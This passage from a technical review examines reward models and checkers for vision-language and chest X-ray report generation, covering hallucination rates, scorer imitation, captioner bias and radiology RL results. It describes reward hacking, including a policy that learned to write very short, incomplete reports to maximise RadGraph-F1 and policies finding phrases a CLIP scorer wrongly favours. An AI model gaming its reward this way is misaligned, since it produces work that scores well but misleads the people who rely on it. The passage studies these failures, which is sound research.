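| With unmodified CLIP as the scorer | 8.7% | 24.4% | 41.7% |
| With PSRD | 3.9% | 20.1% | 48.2% |
| Trained with RLAIF-V instead | 2.9% | 16.0% | 50.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 7.1% | 37.6% | 55.8% |
| With PSRD | 4.7% | 21.1% | 45.3% |

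PSRD halved the share of invented objects in LLaVA 1.5's captions without changing the model's weights. RLAIF-V did better on all three measures, but it requires training the model. PSRD also made captions less complete. LLaVA-NeXT's coverage fell by 10.5 points, a loss of nearly a fifth of what it had mentioned before.

LLaVA's verdicts were correct for 87.4% of 3,407 samples, compared with about 62% for always choosing the more common label. AMBER's automatic tool, which looks for objects, supplied the reference labels, so the result is little evidence of accuracy on attributes or relations. On MHal-detect, a set of annotated sentences, the trained scorer was 72.0% accurate and an ordinary CLIP model was 68.9% accurate. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the published precision and recall imply a different mix of true and false sentences for each model, even though both were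 tested on the same set.

Self-labelling also failed for two of the other models. InstructBLIP was poor at detecting its own hallucinations, and a scorer based on LLaVA-NeXT's verdicts brought little improvement. For both, the team instead used the scorer trained on LLaVA 1.5's verdicts. They reasonably present this as evidence that the scorer generalises, but it also means that a model can't always supply its own reward.

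PSRD compares only a handful of candidates for each phrase, so it has few chances to pick one that CLIP scores highly for the wrong reasons. A policy trained against the same scorer for hundreds of steps would have many more chances to find such phrases.

### Imitating a scorer that has the facts

A scorer with privileged context could also train one without it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) does something similar for a judge that compares two answers to a prompt. The judge writes its own list of criteria, applies them and names a winner. During training, the same model recomputes the probability of each token in that text with a high-quality reference rubric added to its input. Tokens that become more probable with the rubric get more weight in training, and the others get less. After training, the judge works without the rubric.

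For images, captions would take the place of the rubric. But a good rubric depends mostly on the question, which the judge can read, while a caption may contain details that the scorer can't make out. Suppose a scorer with reliable captions gives +2 for mentioning a helmet that is there and −2 for mentioning one that isn't. A second scorer learns to imitate it from image features that look the same in every case. If its training minimises the squared error, it learns the average,

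$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$$

and again rewards every mention of a helmet.

*ViCuR* (2026) raises a similar concern about a student policy that learns from a teacher with extra information. If the teacher's guidance depends on an answer that the student can't see, the student may learn shortcuts instead of using the image. *ViCuR* therefore limits the extra information to visual cues that the student could recover from its own input.

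Training a scorer to imitate a teacher that sees captions helps more when the scorer can detect a visual detail but doesn't use it, as in about half of the judge's errors in Park and colleagues' experiment. In those cases, the teacher would penalise the false answer, and the scorer would have the visual information it needs to learn to do the same.

### When the substitute makes the policy's mistakes

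Captions, verdicts and scores from a model all bring that model's errors into the reward. The helmet calculation shows why it matters whether the policy makes the same errors. Let a captioning model mention a helmet with probability $m$ when there is one and with probability $f$ when there isn't. A reward model that learns from human labels and these captions then gives a mention of the helmet one of two bonuses:

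$$\Delta_{\text{mentioned}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{m}{f}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{silent}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{1-m}{1-f}$$

With $p$ = 80% as before, three kinds of captioner give these values:

| Captioner | $m$ | $f$ | Bonus if the caption mentions a helmet | Bonus if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 90% | 1% | 5.89 | −0.91 |
| Stronger model | 90% | 30% | 2.48 | −0.56 |
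| Model with the policy's eyesight | 90% | 90% | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The third captioner mentions helmets equally often whether or not they are there, so its captions don't help show whether a helmet is present, and the reward model again rewards every guess. It has learned from the human labels to ignore these captions. A judge instructed to trust the reference would do worse, since it would confirm a nonexistent helmet in 90% of the images that lack one.

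A checker's overall accuracy can hide how often it accepts false claims. If one claim in ten is false, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the false claims. A better test is to have people mark a few hundred of the policy's claims as true or false, then count how many of the false ones the checker accepts.

OmniLMM's success as its own checker shows that a checker can work even when it resembles the model it scores. Some of a model's hallucinations arise because the text it has already written makes an object seem likely. When asked about that object separately, without the earlier text, the same model can catch the error. Errors that the model makes every time still get through, as they do with VCap's model-written references. That may be why OmniLMM improved much more on Object HalBench, which tests long descriptions, than on MMHal-Bench, where hallucinated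 answers fell only from 35 to 31 out of 96.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a reference-free reward in a text-only experiment on mathematics and found that it helped least where the policy was weakest. The reward came from a language model converted to give a probability for each possible verdict. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH500 by 4.65 points. On the 1,758 training problems that the policy mostly failed at first, the reward still helped, but less than the answer key did.

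### Written reports in radiology

In some fields, people write references as part of their ordinary work. Radiologists write a report on each chest X-ray, and one public collection, MIMIC-CXR, has 377,110 X-rays from 227,835 examinations. During training, the policy writes its own report from the X-ray, and its reward depends on how that report compares with the radiologist's.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned RadVLM, an 8B model, on chest X-rays, then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using eight reports per X-ray. The reward was RadCliQ, which combines similarity of wording, agreement on a set of common findings, and RadGraph-F1, a measure of overlap in clinical terms and the relations between them. They also tried RadGraph-F1 alone as the reward. In the table, CheXbert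 F1 measures agreement on 14 findings, and GREEN is a language-model judge of clinical errors that was not used in either reward.

| Reward | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Average report length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 characters |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 characters |
| RadGraph-F1 alone | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 characters |

Using RadCliQ as the reward improved the reports on both measures. GREEN can give longer reports higher scores, but the reports became shorter, so length doesn't explain the gain. With RadGraph-F1 alone as the reward, the policy learned to write very short reports that left out much of the important information. Both rewards used the same radiologists' reports as references, so having references didn't by itself prevent reward hacking.

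Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, started with a similar reward for their model, UniRG-CXR. They then added a term, $1/(\text{errors}+1)$, based on a language model's count of clinical errors relative to the radiologist's report. Four radiologists rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Model | Overall rating | Significant false findings per report | Significant omissions per report |
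|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 0.533 | 1.283 |

UniRG-CXR made about 40% fewer significant false findings than GPT-5 but only 10% fewer omissions. The radiologists compared finished systems trained on different data, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the reward.

*Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) points out that a single score for a whole report also gives little guidance about individual abnormalities. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) score each region of the chest separately, using a dataset that links report phrases to marked areas. When they rewarded only the location, the policy marked the right areas but repeated the same findings. When they rewarded only the findings,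 it attached correct findings to the wrong areas and did worse than with no reward. Their final reward credits a finding only if the policy's box sufficiently overlaps the right area.

Radiology reports, like captions, are incomplete. A report that says "no pleural effusion" rules out fluid around the lungs, but one that doesn't mention effusion leaves open whether the patient has it. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) examines how scorers treat findings that a report doesn't mention. The policy fills in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A checking model then receives the checklist and a sentence from a report, without the image, and classifies whether the checklist supports the sentence. The policy receives a reward when this classification matches a label extracted from the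 report.

Eight checking models disagreed widely about findings that the checklist left out. When a sentence correctly ruled out such a finding, one model accepted the sentence 1.0% of the time and another 97.0%. The choice of checker also changed how much the policy seemed to have learned. Filling in every missing entry as "absent" and putting the findings in a fixed order raised the measured gain from 3.8 to 6.0 points with the checker used in training, but lowered it from 7.0 to 3.1 points with an independent medical checker.

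On new patients, using the policy's checklists unedited, the gain in telling true sentences from false ones was 11.8 points according to the independent checker and 12.6 according to a fixed rule. The policy had started at 2 to 3 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, so it was still far from reliable. The labels came from the original reports, not a new reading of the X-rays, so a policy that found something the radiologist had missed would lose reward.
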